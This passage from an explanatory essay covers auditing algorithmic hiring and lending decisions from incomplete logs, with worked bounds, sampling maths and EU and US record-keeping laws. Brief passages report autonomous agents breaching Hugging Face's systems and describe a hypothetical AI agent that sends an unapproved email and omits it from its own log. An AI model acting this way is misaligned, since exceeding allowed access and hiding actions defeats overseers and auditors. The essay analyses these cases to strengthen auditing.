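Each vendor can also look acceptable on its own. If group B's pass rate at each of the three steps were 84.3 percent of group A's, every vendor would meet the four-fifths rule of thumb for hiring, but group B's pass rate over the whole chain would be $0.843^3$, or 60 percent, of group A's. If everyone who passes all three steps attends, this is the same ratio as 18 percent attendance in group B and 30 percent in group A. Identifying the source of the disparity would require records from each step. If the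 employer's file includes only people who saw the vacancy and applied, it omits people to whom the job board never showed it, much as police stop files omit people whom officers did not stop.

The problem is easier to handle when every step is recorded. In *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring*, Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied emergency patients in a Boston-area hospital system, where staff could send a patient home, to a hospital ward or to intensive care. The data included these decisions, but included deaths only for admitted patients. They estimated that women needed a 5.1 percent risk of death to enter intensive care, compared with 4.5 percent for men. They describe the difference as small and don't claim to explain it.

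They obtained single numbers by assuming that clinicians admit a patient when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and that those risks follow a particular distribution. In simulations, their model estimated how patients' characteristics affect risk with about an eighth of the error of a simpler model that counted every unrecorded outcome as a survival. The simulations used the model's own assumptions, though, so they don't show how well it would work if clinicians behave differently.

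### Updates that mix several models in one file

Vendors update their software, so a log may combine decisions from several versions. Suppose the old version of a tool invited half of applicants and a new, stricter version invites a fifth. Neither version considers group. If three-quarters of group A applied before the update and only a quarter of group B did, the tool invited 42.5 percent of group A and 27.5 percent of group B. An auditor with good evidence on take-up could correctly establish this gap but wrongly attribute it to disparate treatment.

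Computing separate bounds for each version avoids this mistake but leaves a smaller sample for each. The auditor needs to know when the vendor changed the software, and dates are not enough if the vendor runs two versions at once. If the vendor assigns applicants to versions at random, the mixture itself can't favour one group, but in the pooled log an opposite disparity in one version may still mask a serious disparity in the other.

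Retraining a model in the same way may change which group it serves worst. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, trained models on American census data to predict outcomes such as income and employment. The combination of race and sex with the lowest accuracy changed in 58 percent of comparisons between runs that differed only in their random seed, which also affected the sample of data. Many of these groups had similar accuracy, so the changes often involved only small differences. Still, an audit of last year's model may be a poor guide to which group this year's model serves worst.

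### Offers that change take-up

Some systems decide the terms of an offer as well as whether to make one. Suppose a lender used to charge everyone 6 percent interest, and 70 percent of approved borrowers in each group took the loan. Its new software approves half of each group's applicants but charges group A 8 percent and group B 15 percent. Take-up falls to 60 percent in group A and 36 percent in group B, so 30 percent of all applicants in group A and 18 percent in group B take a loan.

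An auditor who still assumes that at least 70 percent of approved borrowers accept their loans will wrongly conclude that the software approved group A more often. If the auditor then learns the true take-up rates, they will find equal approval rates and might clear the software. That would be a worse mistake, because the software offered group B much more expensive loans.

The auditor can do better by defining the favourable decision as an offer at 8 percent or less. If each borrower gets only one offer, the 18 percent of group B who accepted a loan at 15 percent can't have received the cheaper offer, so at most 82 percent of group B received it. At least 30 percent of group A received it, so these bounds don't establish a gap between the groups.

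Differences in wording are harder to find in the records. If a language model writes interview invitations and uses a warmer tone for one group, that group may attend more often even though the tool invited both at the same rate. A take-up floor from an earlier trial would apply only if the new messages were as persuasive as the old ones. The bail experiment required the related assumption that the tool's recommendation affected arrestees only through the judge's decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that this assumption would fail if a judge told an arrestee about the recommendation and that changed the arrestee's behavior.

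### Querying the model directly

An auditor who can run the software can observe its decisions directly instead of inferring them from later choices. The auditor can submit the same application twice, changing only the name or stated group, and compare the answers. This reveals both $D_i(A)$ and $D_i(B)$ for one file, whereas a log of real applicants records only one of them. With enough pairs, the auditor can also count how many decisions change in each direction, so opposite effects can't cancel out unnoticed. If the model's answers vary at random, the auditor has to repeat each query. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoided this with Llama 3 by using a setting that always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

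Changing the name on applications gives much better evidence of how a model responds to names than bounds from attendance records do. It doesn't by itself show how the employer's whole system treats real applicants. Suppose changing the name reverses the model's decision for 10 percent of borderline applications and for no others. An audit that uses only borderline applications will produce a rate of 10 percent, but if only one real applicant in twenty is borderline, the rate among all real applicants is 0.5 percent.

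The deployed system may also differ from the model that the auditor queries. The employer may remove names before the model reads an application, which eliminates the name effect but still lets the model respond to schools or neighbourhoods. The employer may also add its own instructions, set a different threshold or rank applicants against each other. A recruiter may then ignore the result, as the Dane County judge often did. A query test could therefore find discrimination that does not affect real applicants, or miss discrimination that arises elsewhere in the process.

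Outsiders often can't query a deployed system. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), which studies why organisations abandon algorithms, found that large audits based on such queries were highly effective in prompting organisations to do so. But critics could not freely query systems that an organisation's staff operated, such as those social workers use to assess child-welfare cases. Some critics instead collected data, with consent, from people whom an algorithm had affected or would affect.

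Auditors can have limited access even after a serious incident. When autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The investigators could not query the main model involved.

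A company could also answer an auditor's queries dishonestly. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small models by sometimes returning the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor submitted. Their detector did no better than guessing when it had only yes-or-no answers, however many queries it used. It did better when it also had the model's raw scores and internal calculations. An auditor with query access therefore still needs some reason to believe that the answers come from the system used on real applicants.

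### How often limited audits are inconclusive

If the answers are honest, the number of queries matters more than access to the model's internal workings. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with different gaps between two groups and tried to estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. With enough computing power to analyse the answers, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Access to internal calculations reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of outputs the auditor can already see. The models were simple, with only five inputs, so the exact numbers may not apply to large language models.

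*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) measures how often an audit fails to reach a verdict. The simulated auditor saw only a model's yes-or-no predictions of whether people earned more than $50,000. It tested whether the gap between men and women exceeded 5 points, and stopped when the evidence was strong enough or it had used all its queries (at most 4,000). The researchers ran each audit 20 times.

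| Actual gap, in points | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| 7.5 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 8.2 | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| 8.9 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| 9.2 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 17.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 17.2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first four rows compare only men and women who actually earned more than $50,000, which left fewer people to query. The other rows compare all men and women. Of the 160 audits, 47 were inconclusive and 2 were wrong. Gaps of about 17 points took around 200 queries to detect, but audits of gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points were usually still inconclusive after more than 2,000.

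When the auditor saw the model's raw scores before their conversion into probabilities, the average number of queries for the 9.2-point gap fell from 2,349 to 708. Richer outputs like these gave no consistent benefit for the 7.5- and 8.2-point gaps. More queries would eventually settle these cases, but more applicants would not narrow the range from the interview log.

Small samples can also show a gap in the wrong direction. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of models that predicted reoffending in Georgia and public health coverage in New York. In the Georgia data, one model's actual gap was 7 points, but more than 10 percent of samples of 1,000 people and a quarter of samples of 500 showed a gap in the opposite direction.

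In one of their scenarios, which resembles an audit of hidden decisions, the auditor knows people's characteristics, groups and actual outcomes but can't see the model's predictions, and so trains a copy of the model. The copy gave reliable estimates when the auditor knew what type of model the organisation used and how it had set the model up. For the Georgia data, however, the auditor needed data on about 2.6 times as many people to get estimates close to those from the original. A copy also can't reveal a rule that somebody added to the real system after training, such as an automatic rejection for certain addresses.

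Incomplete records can distort an audit more than small samples can. Zaccour and colleagues deleted 1 percent of the values of the five most important features, but only for the disadvantaged group. On average, 72 percent of the auditor's estimates stayed within the full audit's margin of error when the original model was available, but only 25 percent did when the auditor had to use a copy. Leaving out an important feature usually made a large disparity look smaller. Some organisations protect privacy by offering artificial records that imitate the real data. These records hid disparities so consistently that the researchers advise against using them in audits.

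Evidence on missing demographic labels is less clear. Tomar studied audits that compare several ways of making a model fairer and recommend one. Hiding some or all of the group labels changed the recommendation in 37 percent of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 54 percent. Those reruns also drew new samples of people, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

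Tomar hid labels only while training and applying the models, then used all of them to measure the disparities. The result is therefore not evidence that an auditor can measure a disparity without labels. Whether an auditor can do so depends on how well the available proxies separate the groups, as the postcode example shows.

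## Which records would settle the question

If an operator recorded every decision along with the applicant's group, an auditor could calculate the exact size of the decision gap. Many operators keep only a partial log, such as one from a single office or from the months since an upgrade. How much an auditor can learn from a partial log depends on how many decisions are missing and, even more, on who chose which ones to keep.

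### A log with gaps

Suppose the tool's true invitation rates are 40 percent for group A and 30 percent for group B, and that, as before, 30 percent of group A and 18 percent of group B attend. The operator logs a share $q$ of each group's decisions. Invitation rates are the same among logged and unlogged applicants, but the auditor cannot assume this.

Without that assumption, the tool could have refused every unlogged applicant in group A and invited every unlogged applicant in group B. The lowest possible rate for A and the highest possible rate for B are therefore

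$$0.40q \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.30q + (1-q)$$

The log establishes a gap only if the first number is larger than the second, which requires $1.10q > 1$, so the log must cover more than 91 percent of decisions. In general, the log must cover more than $1/(1+g)$ of decisions to establish a true gap of $g$. Even a 50-point gap requires a log that covers more than two-thirds of decisions.

Attendance records help a little. If 30 percent of the unlogged applicants in group A attended, the tool must have invited them, and A's lowest possible rate rises to $0.40q + 0.30(1-q)$. B's highest possible rate stays where it was, because the tool could have invited all the absentees. The condition becomes

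$$0.40q + 0.30(1-q) > 0.30q + (1-q), \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.80q > 0.70$$

so the log still has to cover more than 87.5 percent of decisions. The table gives the bounds on the gap in points. Its last column adds the assumption that at least half of the unlogged applicants whom the tool invited attended.

| Share of decisions logged | Log alone | Log and attendance | Log, attendance and a take-up floor of 50% |
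|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −100 to 100 | −70 to 82 | −6 to 42 |
| 50% | −45 to 55 | −30 to 46 | 2 to 26 |
| 80% | −12 to 28 | −6 to 24 | 7 to 16 |
| 90% | −1 to 19 | 2 to 17 | 8 to 13 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Assuming the floor, a log of 37.5 percent is enough. The log also provides some evidence for the floor, since 60 percent of the logged invitees from group B attended. The auditor must still assume that unlogged invitees behave somewhat like logged ones, but their take-up can be 10 points lower.

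### A small random sample

A random sample needs far fewer records. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 10-point gap with a test at the 5 percent level, the auditor needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.30 \times 0.70)}{0.10^2} \approx 353$$

decisions from each group. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. If each group has 100,000 applicants, this is about a third of 1 percent of the decisions, compared with 91 percent for the worst-case bounds. The random draw makes the difference. It gives every decision the same chance of selection, so the unsampled decisions can differ from the sampled ones only by luck, and the auditor can calculate how much luck might matter.

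A sample of 350 decisions per group can detect the gap, but can only measure it to within about 7 percentage points either way. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 4,300 decisions per group. An auditor looking for disparate treatment would also want to compare applicants with similar qualifications, and would need a large enough sample in each qualification band.

A sample that the operator picks has none of these properties. Suppose each group has 10,000 applicants and the operator hands over 350 genuine records from each, of which 120 are invitations. The invitation rates in these records are equal, although the tool invited 4,000 people from group A and 3,000 from group B. An auditor who doesn't know how the operator chose the records can conclude only that the gap in invitation rates is between −96.5 and 96.5 percentage points. Even an honest operator can supply a skewed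 sample. If a vendor deletes refused applicants' files after a month to protect their privacy, the remaining records will contain too high a share of invitations.

The auditor should therefore draw the sample from a complete list of applicants after the tool has made its decisions. If the operator knew in advance which applications the auditor would check, it could handle them differently. The operator also has to produce nearly all the sampled records. If 10 percent are missing and the rest show rates of 40 and 30 percent, the worst-case range for the gap in the sample is −1 to 19 points, before accounting for sampling error. The 91 percent threshold applies again, but it is much easier to meet for 350 records than for 100,000.

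In a take-up survey, the auditor asks invited people whether they attended. The random sample would include about 140 invitees from group A and 105 from group B, so the auditor could estimate take-up at 75 percent for A, give or take 7 points, and 60 percent for B, give or take 9. These estimates are most useful for a period with attendance records but no decision log. If last year's attendance was 30 percent for A and 18 percent for B, dividing by the take-up rates and allowing for their margins of error implies that the tool invited at least 36.5 percent of group A and at most 35.6 percent of group B. These bounds barely establish a gap, and only if take-up hasn't changed since last year, as it could have if the employer rewrote its invitations.

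If nobody can identify the invitees, the auditor can ask a random sample of applicants who did not attend whether they were invited. About 113 answers per group would be enough to detect the gap, because the attendance log already shows whether the other applicants were invited. But the answers have to be accurate, and some people will have missed an invitation in a spam folder. Without assumptions about people who don't reply, the response rate would also have to exceed 87.5 percent, for the same reason that the log had to.

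### Who writes the record

All these calculations assume that the auditor knows how many decisions are missing. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why a log can't show by itself that it is complete. In Zhao's example, a firm's AI agent emails documents to outsiders, and the firm claims that a person approves every such email. To make the claim auditable, before anyone looks at the evidence, the parties must fix the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records required and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict is that the records support the claim, that they contradict it, or that the claim is undecidable.

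The proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, the agent sent two emails, both with approval, and logged both. In the second, it also sent a third email without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both worlds, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second world and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves "undecidable". The same reasoning produced several different decision gaps from one interview log. A mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through, and that the agent can't alter, would reveal the third email.

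A tamper-proof log can still be incomplete. In a hash chain, each entry contains a short code computed from the previous entry, so anyone who later edits an entry breaks the chain. But if the agent never logs an email, the chain still checks out. Zhao cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the agent software's own log flagged none, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

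The proof assumes that the independent writer records everything accurately and that the operator may omit actions but never invents them. Zhao's worked case uses fictional records, and nobody has yet tested the method on a deployed agent.

One unapproved email contradicts the firm's claim about every email, whereas no single refusal contradicts a claim that the tool invites both groups equally often. An auditor can support the equal-rates claim with a random sample of decisions, provided the sample comes from a complete list. A job board's list of applicants could serve if the employer can't edit it. If all invitations go by email, a mail server's record of them could then supply the decisions, because any applicant missing from that record wasn't invited. In Chicago, the dispatch log played a similar role for traffic stops, though it covered only stops that had happened.

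### What the law requires operators to keep

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to log. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Article 19 requires providers (the companies that develop the systems) to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers (the organisations that use the systems). Annex III lists filtering job applications and targeting job advertisements among the high-risk uses.

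These duties don't apply yet because an amending regulation postponed them. The EU published that regulation on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties will apply to Annex III uses from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. They will apply to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts, from August 2, 2028.

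Even then, the logs may not settle an audit. Article 12 doesn't list the events that hiring software must log, even obvious ones such as an invitation or refusal. As Zhao points out, it also doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim or who must write them. Nor does it require the log to include the applicant's group. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), however, the amending regulation widens the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, which may make it easier to collect group labels lawfully. The Act's documentation rules cover a system's version, but Article 12 doesn't expressly require the log to record the version used for each decision. If an applicant complains after eight months, the operator may already have lawfully deleted the log.

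New York City's Local Law 144 instead bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. For a tool that selects people, the auditor computes the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool moves forward, and the employer publishes the results. These shares are the decision rates, so a good audit under this law would make the bounds unnecessary. But the law doesn't require employers to publish or keep each decision, and auditors may use test data if an employer has too few real cases. Auditors also leave out applicants whose group is unknown, though the employer must publish how many there were. If that number is large, the published rates come from an incomplete log. A tool that only advises a recruiter may fall outside the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human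 discretion.

Since October 2025, California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment-discrimination rules, has required employers to keep the inputs and outputs of automated decision systems, including employment decisions, for four years. Employers must also keep each applicant's race, sex and national origin, though in practice this depends on applicants' willingness to answer. On paper, the regulation is the best of these laws for an auditor, but it covers only records an employer creates or receives. If a tool sends invitations without storing its decisions, there may be no decision data to retain.

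Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, and the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires deployers to keep the records reasonably necessary to show that they complied, for at least three years after each decision. Those records "may include" version identifiers, which the companies that develop the tools must keep. The law does not expressly require anyone to log each decision or the group each person belongs to, and it excludes advertising and search.

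It does, however, require a deployer to send a notice within thirty days to anyone who suffers an adverse outcome that the tool materially influenced. An archive of these notices would contain confirmed refusals, which the interview log lacks. In the example with rates of 40 and 30 percent, the archive would hold notices to 70 percent of group B, so the tool invited at most 30 percent of that group. Attendance shows that it invited at least 30 percent of group A. The tool could still have invited 30 percent of both groups, because the employer might have failed to notify some refused applicants in group A. If the auditor could establish that the archive was complete, the tool must have invited everyone without a notice, and the gap would be exactly 10 points.

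| | Hidden decision | Group label | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Probably, though not named for hiring tools | No | Not expressly for each decision |
| New York City | As a rate for each group, not person by person | Yes, where known | The date the employer began using the tool |
| California | Yes, if the system produced a record | Yes, where applicants supply it | Not expressly |
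| Colorado, from 2027 | Indirectly, through notices of adverse outcomes | No | Developers must keep it; deployers may |

None of these laws requires an operator to keep the decision, the group and the version together for each applicant, or to let an outsider draw a random sample.

### Missing records in American discrimination cases

Federal guidance has covered the employer's side of this problem since 1978. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, still in the EEOC's (2024) regulations, employers should keep records of how their selection procedures affect each race, sex and ethnic group. Employers with many applicants may keep these records for only a sample of them, if the sample suits the applicant population and is large enough. The Guidelines don't require the sample to be random or an outsider to draw it.

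They also call for the employer to examine each step of a hiring process if the whole process has an adverse impact. In the running example, group B's attendance rate is 60 percent of group A's, well below the four-fifths threshold. If attendance counts as the result of the process, the attendance log alone would be a reason to expect records from the screening tool.

If an employer hasn't kept such records and a group is underrepresented in the job compared with the relevant labour market, federal agencies "may draw an inference of adverse impact" from the failure to keep them. The employer therefore bears the consequences of uncertainty that it could have removed. But agencies don't have to draw this inference, and an inference of adverse impact wouldn't show that the tool treated otherwise identical applicants differently.

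The adverse-inference provision may not last. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional, but noted that they were still in effect. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, then removed references to them from its regulations, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines entirely, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that it has sent its proposal to the White House for review. The provision remains in effect until a final rule removes it, but the current EEOC seems unlikely to use it.

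The opinion also stresses that a plaintiff in a disparate-impact case must identify the particular practice that caused the disparity. That is difficult when the only record is an interview list at the end of a chain of vendors. But under Title VII, the federal employment-discrimination statute, a court may treat the whole decision process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its parts can't be separated for analysis. Missing logs could therefore help a plaintiff challenge the disparity in attendance across the whole process, but not obtain a finding about the tool itself.

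Courts can also punish a party for losing evidence. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit, and the lost records can't be replaced. If the loss harmed the other side, the court can order measures to repair the harm. It can presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, or tell a jury to, only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them. An employer that let its tool's log expire after receiving a complaint could face such sanctions. The rule is little help when the tool never kept a log, because no record was lost.

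Federal enforcement has moved away from disparate impact more broadly. After the Justice Department's repeal in December 2025, the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor Departments issued similar rules for programmes that receive federal money, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026). Title VII hasn't changed, so private plaintiffs can still bring impact claims under it, and a Justice Department opinion doesn't bind the courts. Each of the new rules, like the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, still allows unequal outcomes as evidence of intentional discrimination. Selection records therefore still matter, and they may put an employer at greater legal risk if a disparity now supports an accusation of intent.

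Group labels may also become scarcer. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which large employers count their workers by race and sex (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Those reports cover employees, not applicants, so they never contained the hidden decision. But the agency has used them to decide where to look, and they are an obvious source of evidence on underrepresentation.

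### When the range includes zero

A plaintiff in a civil case has to show that discrimination is more likely than not. A range of −6 to 42 points can't do this, even though most of it is on the plaintiff's side of zero, because bounds don't show which values inside them are more likely.

The employer can use the same range to answer an expert who presents the 12-point attendance gap as the tool's decision gap. Because the plaintiff has the burden of proof, the employer may need nothing more. The range doesn't show that the tool is fair, since a gap of 42 points fits the records as well as a gap of zero. The upper end can still limit a claim for damages, because among 1,000 applicants from group B, the tool issued at most 420 fewer invitations than it would have at group A's rate.

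The range is most useful to the plaintiff early in a case, when the parties argue about which records the employer must hand over. An expert can calculate how much each set of records would narrow the range and show, for example, that records of 350 randomly chosen decisions from each group would probably settle a dispute that ten million attendance records can't. If the employer has destroyed the records of its decisions, the same calculation shows how much the loss harmed the plaintiff. The range can also accompany other evidence, as the statistics in *Teamsters* accompanied testimony about individual drivers.

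But if courts always treat an undecidable claim as unproven, operators gain by keeping poor records. In the example with a 10-point gap, bounds from the log and attendance would expose an employer that logged 95 percent of its decisions but not one that logged 85 percent. Lawyers already warn that an employer's own analyses can be used as evidence against it. The National Law Review article advises having lawyers direct such analyses to keep them confidential, but adds that collecting less data would be neither lawful nor prudent.

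An adverse inference reduces this advantage, but it can be unfair to a small employer that loses its records by accident, or whose workforce is unbalanced because few members of a group applied. A duty to keep records of a few hundred decisions per group, chosen at random by an outsider, would be fairer to both sides. A fair operator could use the sample to rule out a large gap, and a plaintiff wouldn't have to rely on a presumption.
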